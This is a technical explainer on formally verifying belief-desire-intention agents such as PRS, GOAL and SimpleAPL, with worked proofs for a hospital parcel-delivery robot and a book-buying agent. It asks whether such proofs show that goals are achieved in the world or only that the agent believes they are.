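# Can formal proofs of agent behaviour hold when the agent has incomplete knowledge of its environment?

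## What is being proved, and about what kind of agent?

Formal verification means proving, by the rules of a logic, that a program has a property its designers want. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that chooses its actions based on its goals (desires), the plans it has already adopted (intentions) and its explicit beliefs about its surroundings. BDI agents are common in robotics, where a machine has to keep working while its surroundings change.

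A BDI agent has only beliefs about the door, the fuel tank or the parcel, and those beliefs may be missing or false. A proof about the agent might therefore concern the parcel itself or only the agent's beliefs about it, and it takes some care to tell which. Proofs about a sorting routine don't have this difficulty, because the routine has its list in memory.

### Where the design comes from

The BDI design goes back to the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), developed at SRI International. *Reactive Reasoning and Planning* (Georgeff and Lansky, 1987) describes PRS controlling a mobile robot called Flakey in an imagined space station. When an astronaut asks for a wrench, the robot works out where the wrench should be, plans a route and goes there. If the wrench is missing, the robot may look for information about where it is, and it returns with either the wrench or an explanation. If a malfunction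 light comes on along the way, the robot interrupts the errand to deal with the fault, then resumes it.

Most planning programs of the time could not do this, because they worked out a whole sequence of actions before executing it. A workshop report in AI Magazine (1988) criticised most of them for assuming either complete knowledge of the world and of their actions' effects, or that any inaccuracies could be corrected at run time. Georgeff and Lansky objected that an agent learns much of what it needs to know only during execution. Someone driving to the airport, for example, finds out which lane to take while driving. PRS therefore has a library of ready-made procedures and delays choosing among them for as long as it can.

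BDI agents, then, were meant for incomplete knowledge from the start. Whether the proofs about them were is another matter.

### The cycle

A BDI agent runs a loop, and the part of the program that drives the loop is the interpreter. Implementations differ in detail, but the steps are roughly these:

1. Perceive. Sensor readings, messages and new requests come in.
2. Update beliefs. The interpreter revises the belief base, which is the set of stored sentences that the agent treats as true.
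3. Find procedures. For the current goal, the interpreter collects the stored procedures that serve that goal.
4. Test applicability. It checks each candidate's applicability condition against the belief base and picks one that passes.
5. Execute. It carries out a step of the chosen procedure. The step may be an action, a test or a subgoal, and a subgoal sends the interpreter back to step 3.
6. Handle failure. If the procedure gets stuck, the interpreter tries another applicable one for the same goal. When none is left, the goal fails.

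*An Operational Semantics for a Fragment of PRS*, by de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, gives exact rules for this loop for a large fragment of PRS. In one example, an agent wants to travel to the university and has three procedures for doing so. The first applies if the destination is within walking distance, the second if the agent and the destination are in the same city, and the third if they are in different cities. The agent believes that it is at home and that home is within walking distance of the university, so it selects walking and keeps the other two procedures in reserve.

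Step 4 does not refer to the actual world, so the agent selects walking even if it is wrong about where it is. De Silva and colleagues' formal description of an agent has five components: a library of procedures, a library of actions, a belief base, a record of the actions executed so far and the current intentions. It has no component for the world itself. The agent may execute an action if the action's precondition holds *in the belief base*, and the belief base is then immediately updated with the action's expected effects. Perception may later correct these entries, but a theorem derived from these rules alone is about the agent's beliefs and actions. Extending it to anything outside the agent requires further assumptions.

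### The parts of a procedure

A small example will serve from here on. A hospital robot carries parcels to a ward that lies behind a door. It has a procedure called *deliver*:

- Goal: `parcel_in_ward`
- Precondition: `holding_parcel` and `door_open`
- Applicability condition: `door_open`
- Body: drive through; release

The body is the recipe. The precondition is what must be true in the world for the body to work. Here, the door must be open and the parcel must be in the gripper. The applicability condition is what the robot checks against its beliefs before it chooses *deliver*. The intended effect is that the parcel is actually in the ward, not just that the robot believes it is.

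The formula `door_open` appears twice in this list, as a description of the door in the precondition and as a query to the belief base in the applicability condition. The two conditions also differ in content, since the robot never tests `holding_parcel`. A designer might leave that test out because the robot only receives this goal after loading, which is reasonable unless the parcel slips off in the corridor.

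The literature names and divides these parts in several ways. Georgeff and Lansky's 1985 report for NASA, *Development of an Expert System for Representing Procedural Knowledge*, describes a forerunner of PRS in which a procedure has a body, a description of its effects and an "invocation condition", which may mention both current goals and known facts. The program they built left out the separate description of effects. It treated any goal in the invocation condition as achieved once the body had succeeded, provided that the facts in the condition also held. The word "fact" can mislead here, because a `fact` condition in that program counts as true if it matches a sentence in the data base. The later PRS also has only an invocation condition and a body. De Silva and colleagues separate the goal from the test on beliefs, which they call the context condition (the most common name for it today),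 and they attach preconditions to single actions. None of the three designs has a separate part for what must be true in the world before the procedure as a whole can work. The four-part division above includes one because the later argument depends on it.

### Triples, boxes and finishing

The standard notation for correctness comes from Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*. He wrote P{Q}R for the claim that if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when it completes. Later authors moved the braces, and the usual form now is

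`{P} body {Q}`

where P is the precondition, Q describes the result, and the whole expression is a Hoare triple.

Triples chain together. Hoare's rule of composition allows two of them to merge when the result of the first part is the precondition of the second. For *deliver*, the two parts might be:

`{holding_parcel ∧ door_open} drive through {holding_parcel ∧ robot_in_ward}`

`{holding_parcel ∧ robot_in_ward} release {parcel_in_ward}`

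(The sign ∧ means "and".) The rule then yields

`{holding_parcel ∧ door_open} drive through; release {parcel_in_ward}`

and this is a proof that the body of *deliver* works. It is only as good as the two triples it started from, and those came from somebody's description of doors, wheels and grippers. One of the things they take for granted is that nobody shuts the door on the robot halfway through. Hoare was clear about the same dependence in ordinary programs. His proofs hold if the implementation conforms to the axioms, and he showed that even the axioms of whole-number arithmetic need care, since machines differ in what they do when a number gets too large to store. For an agent, the counterpart of those axioms is the environment model: the formal description of how the world can change and what the agent can perceive, relative to which the proof is made.

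Hoare's triples also carry the condition that the program finishes. His worked example divides x by y by repeated subtraction. He proves, with no precondition, that on completion the remainder is smaller than y and x equals the quotient times y plus the remainder. If y is zero, the program subtracts zero forever, but the theorem is still true because it concerns only what holds on completion. The theorem establishes partial correctness, meaning that the program is right if it finishes. Total correctness also requires that it finishes. Except for infinite loops, Hoare thought it better to prove partial correctness and rely on the machine to warn of a run it had to abandon. *Axiomatic Approach to Total Correctness of Programs* (Manna and Pnueli, 1975) extended his method so that one proof could cover both correctness and termination.

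The difference matters in practice for robots, because a robot that stays in the corridor forever, waiting for its wheels to turn, satisfies every partial-correctness claim about its deliveries.

Much of the work on agents uses dynamic logic, a logic of actions that grew out of Pratt's reinterpretation of Hoare's rules in 1976. It has a box and a diamond for each program. The formula `[body]Q` means that every terminating run of the body, from the present state, ends in a state where Q is true. The formula `⟨body⟩Q` means that at least one run ends that way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Dynamic Logic* explains, the triple `{P} body {Q}` becomes

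`P → [body]Q`

with the arrow for "implies". The box inherits the weakness of the triple: if no run terminates, `[body]Q` is true whatever Q is. To rule that out one adds a termination claim. `⟨body⟩true` is enough if the body can run in only one way. If it involves chance or choice, that formula guarantees just one run that finishes, and total correctness requires that all of them do.

Dynamic logic also has tests. Singh, Rao and Georgeff, in *Formal Methods in DAI* (distributed artificial intelligence), define `p?` as an action that succeeds without changing anything if p is true and fails if p is false. This causes no problem for a conventional program. When Hoare's division program tests whether y is at most r, the machine reads the actual values of y and r. The hospital robot cannot test the actual state of the door this way. It can only check whether `door_open` follows from its belief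 base.

Singh, Rao and Georgeff also distinguish two uses of logic that are easy to confuse because the mathematics is often similar. An agent can use a logical language internally to reason and act, or a designer can use one from outside to specify the agent and prove things about it. The robot's `door_open` belongs to the internal language and the precondition belongs to the designer's, but someone could write a whole proof without noticing that the two formulas are spelled the same.

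### How beliefs go wrong

The world state determines which formulas are true, while the belief state is whatever the belief base contains. Georgeff and Lansky's 1985 report reasonably counts the system's own internal state as part of the world, but a door is still distinct from the belief base's entry about it. For any formula p, the agent may believe p, believe its negation ¬p ("not p"), or believe neither.

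Knowledge is *incomplete* when a relevant p falls into the last case. If the robot has not been near the ward today, for example, it may have no belief about the door. An agent that recognises such a gap can sometimes act to close it. In the NASA work, diagnosing a fuel cell may require knowing whether the humidity is too high or too low, but the humidity sensor may be broken or absent. Georgeff and Lansky point out that the system can still find out by raising the humidity and watching whether performance improves. Lowering the humidity is riskier, since that could push the cell into a region where it must be shut down at once.

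A belief is *inaccurate* when it is false, and it may have been false from the start. Georgeff and Ingrand, in *Monitoring and Control of Spacecraft Systems Using Procedural Reasoning*, tested PRS on a simulation of the space shuttle's thruster system, where the normal pressure in a propellant tank is about 245 pounds per square inch. In one scenario, a pressure sensor jams at 170 and sets off a low-pressure alarm. An agent that simply stored the reading would believe in a leak that did not exist. PRS avoided this error because its procedures check the alarm, and a second sensor on the same tank gave a different reading.

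The belief may also have been true once and gone *out of date*. The shuttle's valves take about two seconds to move after an astronaut turns the switch, so a correct record that a valve is open can become false almost at once. An agent that inferred the new position from the switch would make the opposite mistake and believe too early that the valve had closed. Georgeff and Ingrand handle this with a procedure that waits up to ten seconds for the switch and the valve's own indicator to agree before it reports a fault. In the hospital, the robot's belief that the ward door is open goes out of date when somebody shuts the door after the robot last looked at it.

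An agent cannot tell a false belief from a true one by examining its beliefs alone, but it can in principle detect a missing belief by checking that neither `door_open` nor `¬door_open` follows from what it has stored. Many agent programs lose this ability by adopting the closed-world assumption, which treats whatever cannot be derived from the belief base as false. For example, De Silva and colleagues define a belief base as a set of positive facts only, but the third of their travel procedures applies when *no* city contains both the agent and its destination. No list of positive facts entails that in ordinary logic, so the test can succeed only if absence from the list counts as falsity. By contrast, the database in the 1985 report could store negations explicitly, which leaves room for "unknown" as a third answer.

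Under the closed-world assumption, a robot that has never seen the door treats it as shut. If the door is open, the assumption has turned the robot's lack of knowledge into a false belief.

### The question for "deliver"

Write `Bel(p)` for "p follows from the robot's belief base". There are at least three things that somebody might mean by having verified *deliver*. One is the claim about the body, which the composition rule produced above:

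`holding_parcel ∧ door_open → [drive through; release] parcel_in_ward`

The statement does not refer to beliefs. Given the environment model, it is true even when the door is shut, because it only describes what happens when the door is open and the parcel is in the gripper.

The hospital wants a claim about arrival. The robot will run *deliver* whenever it has the goal and its test succeeds, and the hospital would like to know that the parcel then gets there:

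`Bel(door_open) → [drive through; release] parcel_in_ward`

This does not follow from the claim about the body alone. We also need reason to believe that the door is open whenever the robot believes it is, and that the robot is holding the parcel, which it has not tested. Even then, the box operator covers only runs that finish.

There is also a claim about belief:

`Bel(door_open) → [drive through; release] Bel(parcel_in_ward)`

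This claim can hold trivially. Suppose the robot's software records the expected effect of each action as it executes it, as de Silva and colleagues' rules do, and the expected effect of "release" is `parcel_in_ward`. Then the claim holds whatever the state of the door, even if the parcel fell off ten minutes ago.

PRS could mark this difference. In its goal language, `(! p)` stands for behaviour that ends with p true, and Georgeff and Lansky note that adding p to the data base could be written `(! (belief p))`. If a proof always used the two forms for their separate purposes, readers could tell whether it was about the world or the agent's beliefs. When a proof writes `parcel_in_ward` for both, readers have to check whether it shows that the parcel arrives or only that the robot will believe so.

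## How does a verification rule show that a procedure reaches its goal?

Hoare's composition rule showed that the body of *deliver* works when the door is open and the parcel is in the gripper. But many steps in an agent's procedures are subgoals, and the agent has to choose other procedures to achieve them. A verification rule for such an agent must turn a proof that a body works under certain conditions into a proof that the procedure achieves its goal. Other proofs must be able to reuse that result when the same goal appears as a subgoal.

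### A logic of networks

Georgeff, Lansky and Bessiere worked out a logic of this kind in *A Procedural Logic* (1985). They describe a procedure, which they call a process, as a network of nodes joined by arcs. Each arc has a goal, and the process moves along the arc by achieving it. Each node has correctness assertions, formulas that must hold when the process is at that node. The process as a whole has a purpose, which is the goal it serves.

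In this style, *deliver* could be a network with three nodes:

- First node: `holding_parcel ∧ door_open`
- Arc: achieve `robot_in_ward`
- Second node: `holding_parcel ∧ robot_in_ward`
- Arc: achieve `gripper_empty`
- Last node: `parcel_in_ward`

The formula on the second node is the one that joined the two triples in the Hoare-style proof. The arcs differ from the original body because they give states to bring about without specifying how. Any process whose purpose is `robot_in_ward` could serve for the first arc.

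The logic interprets a process through its behaviours, which are sequences of world states. Each process has a success set of behaviours in which it works and a failure set of behaviours in which it fails. The logic keeps track of failures because a failed attempt still changes the world. A robot that gets stuck in a doorway has moved, drained its battery and blocked the ward, and whatever it tries next starts from that state.

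Under the declarative semantics, a network is a statement about what happens in the world when someone carries out the process, and that statement can be right or wrong. The operational semantics describes how an interpreter uses the network to achieve a goal. The interpreter looks for a process whose purpose matches the current goal and works through its network, treating the goal on each arc as a new goal to achieve in the same way.

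Georgeff, Lansky and Bessiere claim that every behaviour the interpreter produces satisfies the declarative semantics. One can argue for such a claim by induction on how deeply the subgoals nest. In the base case, a process's arcs need only basic actions, and the claim depends on the descriptions of those actions. The inductive step assumes that the claim holds for every process the interpreter might use for an arc. Each arc's goal is then true when the interpreter reaches the end of that arc, and each node's assertion is true when the interpreter passes that node, so the whole run is one that the network describes.

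The claim doesn't guarantee that the interpreter will find a successful behaviour whenever one exists. It also assumes the networks are correct. If the designer has written a false one, the interpreter will still follow it and the goal may not come about.

### The pile of stones

The paper's slingshot example shows how easily a necessary condition can stay in the background. The example involves a pile of stones, and Georgeff, Lansky and Bessiere remark that the pile must start empty or hold only stones. These two cases are really one. Consider the formula

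`∀x (in_pile(x) → stone(x))`

where ∀ means "for every", so that the whole says that everything in the pile is a stone. This is true of a pile of stones, and it is trivially true of an empty pile. If it is true now and someone adds a stone, it is still true afterwards. It therefore survives any number of additions.

Hoare's rule for loops has the same pattern. If one pass through a loop preserves a formula, called an invariant, then any number of passes preserves it. But the invariant has to be true at the start. If there is a potato at the bottom of the pile, every step of gathering stones can succeed as described and the result still won't be a pile of stones.

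To explain how the agent would know about the potato, Georgeff, Lansky and Bessiere state two conditions: the system can sense whether each correctness assertion holds, and their agent stores no beliefs. When the interpreter checks a node, it therefore examines the pile itself, not a record of it. The check works like the test in Hoare's division program. There is no difference between `door_open` as a fact and `door_open` as a query, because the agent has no belief base to query.

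These conditions make the logic much simpler, which seems to justify them in a first account of procedures, but they are very strong. The hospital robot would have to sense the state of the ward door at the first node of *deliver*, when it may still be two floors below. Someone gathering stones would have to inspect everything in the pile, even what is at the bottom. The sensors would also have to be accurate, unlike the shuttle's pressure sensor that jammed at 170.

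In *Procedural Knowledge*, Georgeff and Lansky (1986) applied a system based on this formalism to controlling an autonomous robot and diagnosing faults on the space shuttle. PRS, which followed, stores beliefs in a database, so its programs do not meet the 1985 conditions. It also runs a more elaborate loop than the 1985 interpreter, so results about that interpreter do not automatically apply to PRS. In 2018, de Silva and colleagues observed that PRS still lacked a formal operational semantics, which made it difficult to verify that PRS programs were correct, so they wrote the rules described earlier.

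### Contexts built by the designer

*The Role of Context in the Analysis and Design of Agent Programs* (Wobcke, 1999) presents a logical system for proving PRS programs correct. The system relies on the context in which a procedure runs. Wobcke takes this context to be both internal (the agent's mental state) and external (the agent's place in the world), and it changes as the agent's surroundings change. The designer determines in advance which contexts are relevant to the agent by constructing contexts for its procedures. The PRS architecture narrows the range further.

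This restores the mental state that the 1985 logic left out. It also lets the designer include assumptions that the agent never tests. For *deliver*, a context might include the assumption that the robot receives this goal only after loading, and a proof could then use `holding_parcel` as a premise. The designer would be vouching that this premise holds in every future run.

In companion work on the correctness of PRS programs, Wobcke treats PRS as a simplified operating system that runs several plans concurrently, each partly executed at any time. A simple interrupt mechanism based on goal priorities lets the agent recover from various contingencies, so it can resume a blocked plan and eventually complete it. Wobcke gives a method for constructing such programs and a formalism for reasoning about them that combines dynamic logic and context-based reasoning.

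Interrupts complicate a proof about a procedure because the composition rule requires the second step to start in the state where the first one ended. Suppose a fire alarm goes off just after the robot has driven into the ward, and the robot puts the parcel down to pull a fire door shut. When it resumes *deliver*, the next step is "release", but `holding_parcel` is now false. The triple for "release" no longer applies, although both original triples are still correct. A proof has to exclude such an interruption or show that the robot picks the parcel up again before it continues.

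Wobcke's *Modelling PRS-Like Agents' Mental States* (2002) reported that a substantial gap remained between abstract logics of belief, desire and intention (BDI) and operational accounts of how agent programs run. Wobcke took a first step towards closing it by combining dynamic logic with a BDI logic. The resulting model describes what an agent believes and intends at a given moment, but not how these beliefs and intentions change. A full proof about a delivery must also cover the changes, since the robot's beliefs will be different by the time it gets to the ward.

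### The general rule

For one procedure running without interruptions, the central inference is short. Write `pre` for the precondition and `app` for the applicability condition. If one can prove

`pre ∧ app → [body]goal`

then one may conclude that the procedure achieves its goal. More exactly, if the agent runs the body from a state where both conditions are true, the goal is true when the body finishes. As before, termination needs its own proof.

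The rule assumes that `pre` and `app` are both true in the state where the body starts. The agent tests `app` before it chooses the procedure, but the interpreter's cycle doesn't test `pre` unless the designer has repeated it in `app`. Otherwise, somebody else has to make sure that `pre` is true.

This becomes clearer when a goal has several procedures. Write `achieve(g)` for the instruction that hands the subgoal `g` to the interpreter, and suppose that the library contains two procedures for it. If we ignore failures for the moment, the instruction amounts to

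`achieve(g) = (app₁?; body₁) ∪ (app₂?; body₂)`

where the sign ∪ means that the interpreter runs one side or the other. Dynamic logic has a law for each of the symbols involved (↔ means "if and only if"):

- Choice: `[a ∪ b]Q ↔ [a]Q ∧ [b]Q`
- Sequence: `[a; b]Q ↔ [a][b]Q`
- Test: `[p?]Q ↔ (p → Q)`

Together they give

`[achieve(g)]g ↔ (app₁ → [body₁]g) ∧ (app₂ → [body₂]g)`

Every procedure for `g` needs a proof, because the interpreter may choose any procedure that passes its test. The traveller with three ways of getting to the university needs three proofs, even if it nearly always walks.

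The preconditions have dropped out of this last formula, and that creates an extra obligation. The verification rule provides `pre₁ ∧ app₁ → [body₁]g`, whereas the formula needs `app₁ → [body₁]g`. To get from one to the other, the caller has to show that `pre₁` is true at the point where it hands over the subgoal. If `C` describes what is known to be true at that point, the caller must prove

`C ∧ app₁ → pre₁`

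and do the same for the second procedure. One way to supply `C` is to have the designer write it down beforehand.

When the first body gets stuck and the interpreter turns to the second, the second body starts from the state in which the first attempt ended, rather than the state that `C` describes. If the robot dropped the parcel during that attempt, an otherwise correct proof about the second body may not apply. The proof therefore also needs to describe the states in which failed attempts can end. The failure sets of the 1985 logic contain this kind of information.

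### *Deliver*, line by line

Here is the full derivation for *deliver*. The first two lines come from the environment model and are the two earlier triples written in dynamic logic notation.

1. `holding_parcel ∧ door_open → [drive through](holding_parcel ∧ robot_in_ward)`
2. `holding_parcel ∧ robot_in_ward → [release]parcel_in_ward`
3. `[drive through](holding_parcel ∧ robot_in_ward → [release]parcel_in_ward)`. Line 2 is true in every state that the model allows, so it is true in any state that driving leads to.
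4. `[drive through](holding_parcel ∧ robot_in_ward) → [drive through][release]parcel_in_ward`. This follows from line 3, because if an implication and its first half are both true after driving, so is its second half.
5. `holding_parcel ∧ door_open → [drive through][release]parcel_in_ward`, from lines 1 and 4.
6. `holding_parcel ∧ door_open → [drive through; release]parcel_in_ward`, from line 5 and the law for sequences.
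7. `(holding_parcel ∧ door_open) ∧ door_open → [drive through; release]parcel_in_ward`. This is line 6 with the applicability condition added.
8. *Deliver* achieves `parcel_in_ward`, from line 7 and the verification rule.

Line 3 depends on line 2 being a general truth about how "release" works for grippers and wards. If line 2 held only in the robot's current state, the proof couldn't apply it to a state the robot has yet to reach.

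Line 7 looks like a formality, since it repeats `door_open` and adds nothing. But the repetition allows something useful. Line 6 also says that if the robot is holding the parcel, then, if the door is open, the body works. By the laws for tests and sequences, this is equivalent to

`holding_parcel → [door_open?; drive through; release]parcel_in_ward`

This formula describes how the robot tests the door and then runs the body when it selects *deliver*. The premise `door_open` is no longer needed, because the robot now tests whether the door is open. The designer or the caller has to guarantee only `holding_parcel`.

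That is a much better result for the hospital, which would otherwise have to promise that the door is open at every delivery. This result depends on `door_open?` testing the door itself. If the robot tests its belief base instead, the instruction is `Bel(door_open)?`. The law for tests then lets us assume only `Bel(door_open)` when we prove that the body works, but line 6 needs `door_open`.

### A subgoal in place of an action

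Now let the body of *deliver* begin with a subgoal, so that it reads `achieve(robot_in_ward); release`. The library has one procedure for this subgoal, called *enter*:

- Goal: `robot_in_ward`
- Precondition: `door_open`
- Applicability condition: `door_open`
- Body: roll to the doorway; cross the threshold

Its proof has the same shape as the last one. The environment model has to provide two facts:

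`door_open → [roll to the doorway](door_open ∧ robot_at_doorway)`

`door_open ∧ robot_at_doorway → [cross the threshold]robot_in_ward`

The first includes the assumption that the door stays open while the robot rolls towards it. From the two together we get

`door_open → [roll to the doorway; cross the threshold]robot_in_ward`

and the verification rule tells us that *enter* achieves its goal. Since *enter* is the only procedure for this goal, and it tests `door_open` first, we also have

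`[achieve(robot_in_ward)]robot_in_ward`

with no premise at all. If the door is shut, the test fails and the subgoal has no finishing run, so the box is trivially true.

The proof of *enter* can't directly replace line 1 in the proof of *deliver*, because line 2 requires `holding_parcel ∧ robot_in_ward` and the proof of *enter* establishes only `robot_in_ward`. The old description of "drive through" included the fact that the robot was still holding the parcel afterwards. *Enter* is a procedure for getting into the ward, so whoever wrote it had no reason to mention parcels.

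The proof needs another fact, that getting into the ward leaves the parcel where it is:

`holding_parcel → [achieve(robot_in_ward)]holding_parcel`

Logicians call this a frame condition, meaning a statement about what an action does not change. The goal language of PRS has an operator for the same purpose, `(# p)`, which stands for behaviour that keeps p true throughout. With the frame condition in place, the rest follows quickly:

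`holding_parcel → [achieve(robot_in_ward)](holding_parcel ∧ robot_in_ward)`

`holding_parcel → [achieve(robot_in_ward); release]parcel_in_ward`

The second of these follows from the first and line 2 by the same steps as before. *Deliver* still tests `door_open` before it starts, but this proof no longer uses that test because *enter* makes its own. The test is still sensible in practice, since it stops the robot from choosing a delivery it can't complete.

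A change elsewhere in the library can invalidate a proof of this kind. Suppose another programmer adds a procedure for getting into the ward when the door is shut. The robot puts down whatever its gripper is holding, pulls the door open and drives in. This procedure achieves `robot_in_ward` and passes the verification rule, but it makes the frame condition false, because the robot will now sometimes leave the parcel in the corridor and arrive with an empty gripper. The proof for *deliver* then fails even though *deliver* itself hasn't changed. Anyone who adds a procedure for a goal therefore has to recheck the proofs that use that goal as a subgoal.

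### Why the formulas have to be in one language

The same pattern works for bodies with any number of steps. The proof needs a formula for each point between two steps, like the assertions on the nodes of the 1985 networks. The precondition and the applicability condition must entail what the first step needs. The result of each step, together with whatever the frame conditions preserve, must entail what the next step needs, and the result of the last step must entail the goal.

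One formula can entail another only if they share some vocabulary. If *enter* had the goal `robot_in_ward` and the next step required `location(robot, ward_3)`, the goal would not entail the requirement until somebody added an axiom making the two equivalent. A large library of procedures written by many people would need a great many such axioms, all of them correct.

Writing facts and tests in the same language removes the need to translate between them. The designer uses one set of formulas for goals, preconditions and applicability conditions, so the result of one step can be, word for word, the condition of the next. The interpreter can also find a procedure for a subgoal by matching the subgoal against the stored goals. Georgeff and Lansky describe their formalism as an executable specification language, meaning that the text that states facts about the effects of actions is also the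 program that the system runs.

The same convenience hides a second connection, between the world and the belief base. Suppose that the robot has a cautious procedure for letting go of things, with the applicability condition `robot_in_ward`, so that it doesn't drop parcels in corridors. *Enter* makes `robot_in_ward` true. With a shared language, the condition for letting go is then satisfied and the chain holds. If we mark beliefs, *enter* gives us `robot_in_ward`, and the test for letting go is `Bel(robot_in_ward)`. Neither formula entails the other. Joining them takes two further premises:

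`robot_in_ward → Bel(robot_in_ward)`

`Bel(robot_in_ward) → robot_in_ward`

The first premise means that the robot notices when it has arrived. Without it, the robot might sit in the ward holding the parcel, still looking for an applicable procedure. A partial-correctness proof allows this failure to finish. The second premise is the true-belief assumption: if the agent believes a condition, that condition holds in the world. Partial correctness can depend on this premise, because without it the robot might release the parcel in the corridor and finish the procedure without achieving the goal.

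In a shared language, both premises become `robot_in_ward → robot_in_ward`, so nobody has to write them down. This was legitimate for the 1985 agent, which could sense every condition and stored no beliefs. PRS agents store beliefs, as do agents written in later languages with proof systems, such as GOAL and SimpleAPL, so a proof about any of them needs another source for the two premises.

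## What do the proof systems of agent programming languages establish?

GOAL and SimpleAPL are agent programming languages, each with an accompanying logic, and Goal Decomposition Trees are a method for designing agents and proving their designs correct. Their designers present all three as ways to prove that an agent achieves its goals. But a proof of `Bel(parcel_in_ward)` shows only that the agent believes the parcel is in the ward, which is less useful to the hospital than a proof of `parcel_in_ward`, which shows that the parcel is there. It therefore matters whether a proof's conclusion is about the agent's beliefs or its environment.

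### GOAL's mental states

De Boer, Hindriks and colleagues introduced GOAL in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* to close a gap between theory and practice. In agent logics a goal was a state to bring about, while in most agent programming languages it was a sequence of actions to carry out. A GOAL agent's goals are states to bring about.

A GOAL agent has a mental state ⟨Σ, Γ⟩, where Σ is its belief base and Γ its set of goals. Both contain formulas from one and the same logical language, and they have to meet four conditions:

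- The beliefs are consistent.
- No goal follows from the beliefs, so the agent never pursues what it already believes to be true.
- Each goal is consistent by itself. Two goals may still contradict each other, since an agent can want to be at home and at the movies at different times.
- Whatever follows from a goal is also a goal, unless the agent already believes it.

A second language describes these mental states. `B(p)` means that p follows from the belief base (`Bel(p)` in the earlier notation) and `G(p)` means that p is a goal. A program is a set of conditional actions such as

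`B(door_open) ∧ G(parcel_in_ward) → do(drive through)`

where the arrow means that the agent may choose the action if the condition on the left is true.

So GOAL does mark beliefs, unlike the general rule for procedures, but it has no way to write p without a mark. Every formula about a mental state combines `B` and `G` formulas, and even "true" is an abbreviation for `B(p ∨ ¬p)`. The temporal language on top adds formulas for the start of a run and for whether an action is enabled, but none for the state of the environment, such as whether a door is open. GOAL's logic therefore cannot express or prove the statement "the parcel is in the ward".

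A basic action in GOAL is likewise an update of the belief base, after which the agent drops any goal it now believes it has achieved. The triple `{φ} a {ψ}` means that if φ is true and the action is enabled, ψ must be true in the mental state the action produces. It also requires ψ to be true already if φ is true and the action is not enabled, because then nothing happens. De Boer and colleagues count this as total correctness, because attempting an action always leads to a next state.

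The language comes with triples for adopting and dropping goals. The designer has to write the rest: when each action is enabled, what it changes and what it leaves alone. For the hospital robot, one of these would be

`{B(holding_parcel ∧ robot_in_ward)} release {B(parcel_in_ward)}`

This triple describes how the robot updates its records, so a programmer can make it true without examining the gripper. It looks like the earlier triple for "release" with a `B` in front of each formula.

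### From single actions to whole runs

An agent keeps choosing actions, so its run is an endless sequence of mental states. GOAL's logic has three operators for such runs:

- `φ unless ψ`: once φ is true, it stays true until ψ becomes true, which may never happen.
- `φ ensures ψ`: the same, except that ψ does become true at some point.
- `φ ↦ ψ`, read "φ leads to ψ": ψ becomes true at some point after φ, possibly by way of several `ensures` steps.

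The attraction of the system is that all three come down to triples about single actions. To prove `φ unless ψ`, one shows for every conditional action b in the program that

`{φ ∧ ¬ψ} b {φ ∨ ψ}`

Either φ survives the action or ψ replaces it. To prove `φ ensures ψ`, one also needs at least one action b with

`{φ ∧ ¬ψ} b {ψ}`

and an assumption of fairness, namely that the agent considers every one of its actions again and again. The helpful action then gets its turn. The proof needs only the program text, which is a real saving, since the number of possible runs grows exponentially with the size of the program.

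### The shopping agent

De Boer and colleagues apply all this to an agent that buys two books from an online shop, Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* (T) and Bratman's *Intentions, Plans, and Practical Reason* (I). Its program has four conditional actions, and each "if" refers to the agent's beliefs and goals:

1. If it is on the user's home page or the cart page and wants a book, it goes to the shop's main page.
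2. If it is on the main page and wants a book that isn't in the cart, it searches for that book.
3. If it is on the page of a book it wants, it puts the book in the cart, and the cart page appears.
4. If a book it wants is in the cart, it pays for everything in the cart. This action is enabled only on the cart page.

The theorem is

`Bcond ∧ G(bought(T) ∧ bought(I)) ↦ B(bought(T) ∧ bought(I))`

where `Bcond` describes the agent's beliefs at the start: it is on the home page, neither book is in the cart, and nobody can be on two pages at once. De Boer and colleagues gloss the conclusion as "buying (or believing to have bought)" the books. Only the part in brackets matches the formula. If the bank refused the payment and the agent recorded a purchase anyway, the theorem would be just as true.

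The proof is a chain of seven `ensures` steps. The agent goes from the home page to the main page, then to one book's page, then to the cart page with that book in the cart. In the fourth step it returns to the main page, having either paid for the first book or left it in the cart. It then finds the second book, puts it in the cart, and pays. De Boer and colleagues work through the first step in detail and leave the others to the reader.

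The seventh step fails for the program as printed. Suppose the agent puts the first book in the cart, returns to the main page without paying, and adds the second book. It is now on the cart page and still wants both books. It may pay, but the first conditional action also applies, so it may go back to the main page instead. It is then stuck, because it can search only for books that aren't in the cart, it can pay only on the cart page, and no action takes it from the main page to the cart. Fairness doesn't help, because paying is never enabled, however often the agent considers it. A small repair is to let the agent leave the cart page only if some book it wants is not in the cart yet.

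### What a machine check adds

A mistake like this is an ordinary gap in a proof, of the kind that computers are good at finding. It does not come from false beliefs, because the agent is right about every page it visits.

Jensen (2022), in *Machine-Checked Verification of Cognitive Agents*, formalised a verification framework for GOAL agents in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that accepts a theorem only when each step follows by its rules. Proving the seventh step in such a system would require a triple for every conditional action, including the one that leaves the cart page, and the triple for that action is false.

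The rules themselves benefit as well. GOAL's rule for a conditional action `ψ → do(a)` has two premises, one for the case where ψ is true and the agent acts, and one for the case where ψ is false and it does nothing. The paper first gives the rule correctly:

`from {φ ∧ ψ} a {χ} and (φ ∧ ¬ψ) → χ, conclude {φ} ψ → do(a) {χ}`

In the paper's final list of rules, φ and χ are swapped in the second premise, which makes that premise trivial whenever φ is "true". As printed, the rule would let us prove that "if you believe the door is open, drive through" leaves every robot believing it is in the ward, including a robot that believes the door is shut and stays in the corridor. The swap is surely a typo, and a proof assistant would reject any attempt to prove this version sound.

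But proofs in Isabelle assume that the designer's triples are correct. Isabelle can't check "after paying, the agent believes it has bought the book" against the shop's accounts. Even in a machine-checked proof, the last formula begins with the belief operator `B`, so it describes what the agent believes rather than what is true in its environment.

### SimpleAPL and its translated programs

SimpleAPL is a cut-down version of an agent language called 3APL. Alechina, Dastani and colleagues (2008), in *Reasoning about agent execution strategies*, give it a logic that is essentially propositional dynamic logic with `B` and `G` added. The agent's beliefs and goals are literals, meaning simple statements or their negations. Its rules look much like the procedures in this report. *Deliver* becomes

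`parcel_in_ward ← door_open | drive through; release`

with the goal first, then the test on beliefs, then the body.

A formula such as `[a]Q` contains a program expression `a`, so one first translates the agent's program into an expression of this kind. Actions stay as they are, and tests become tests on beliefs. For example, "if door_open then drive through else call a porter" turns into

`(B(door_open)?; drive through) ∪ (¬B(door_open)?; call a porter)`

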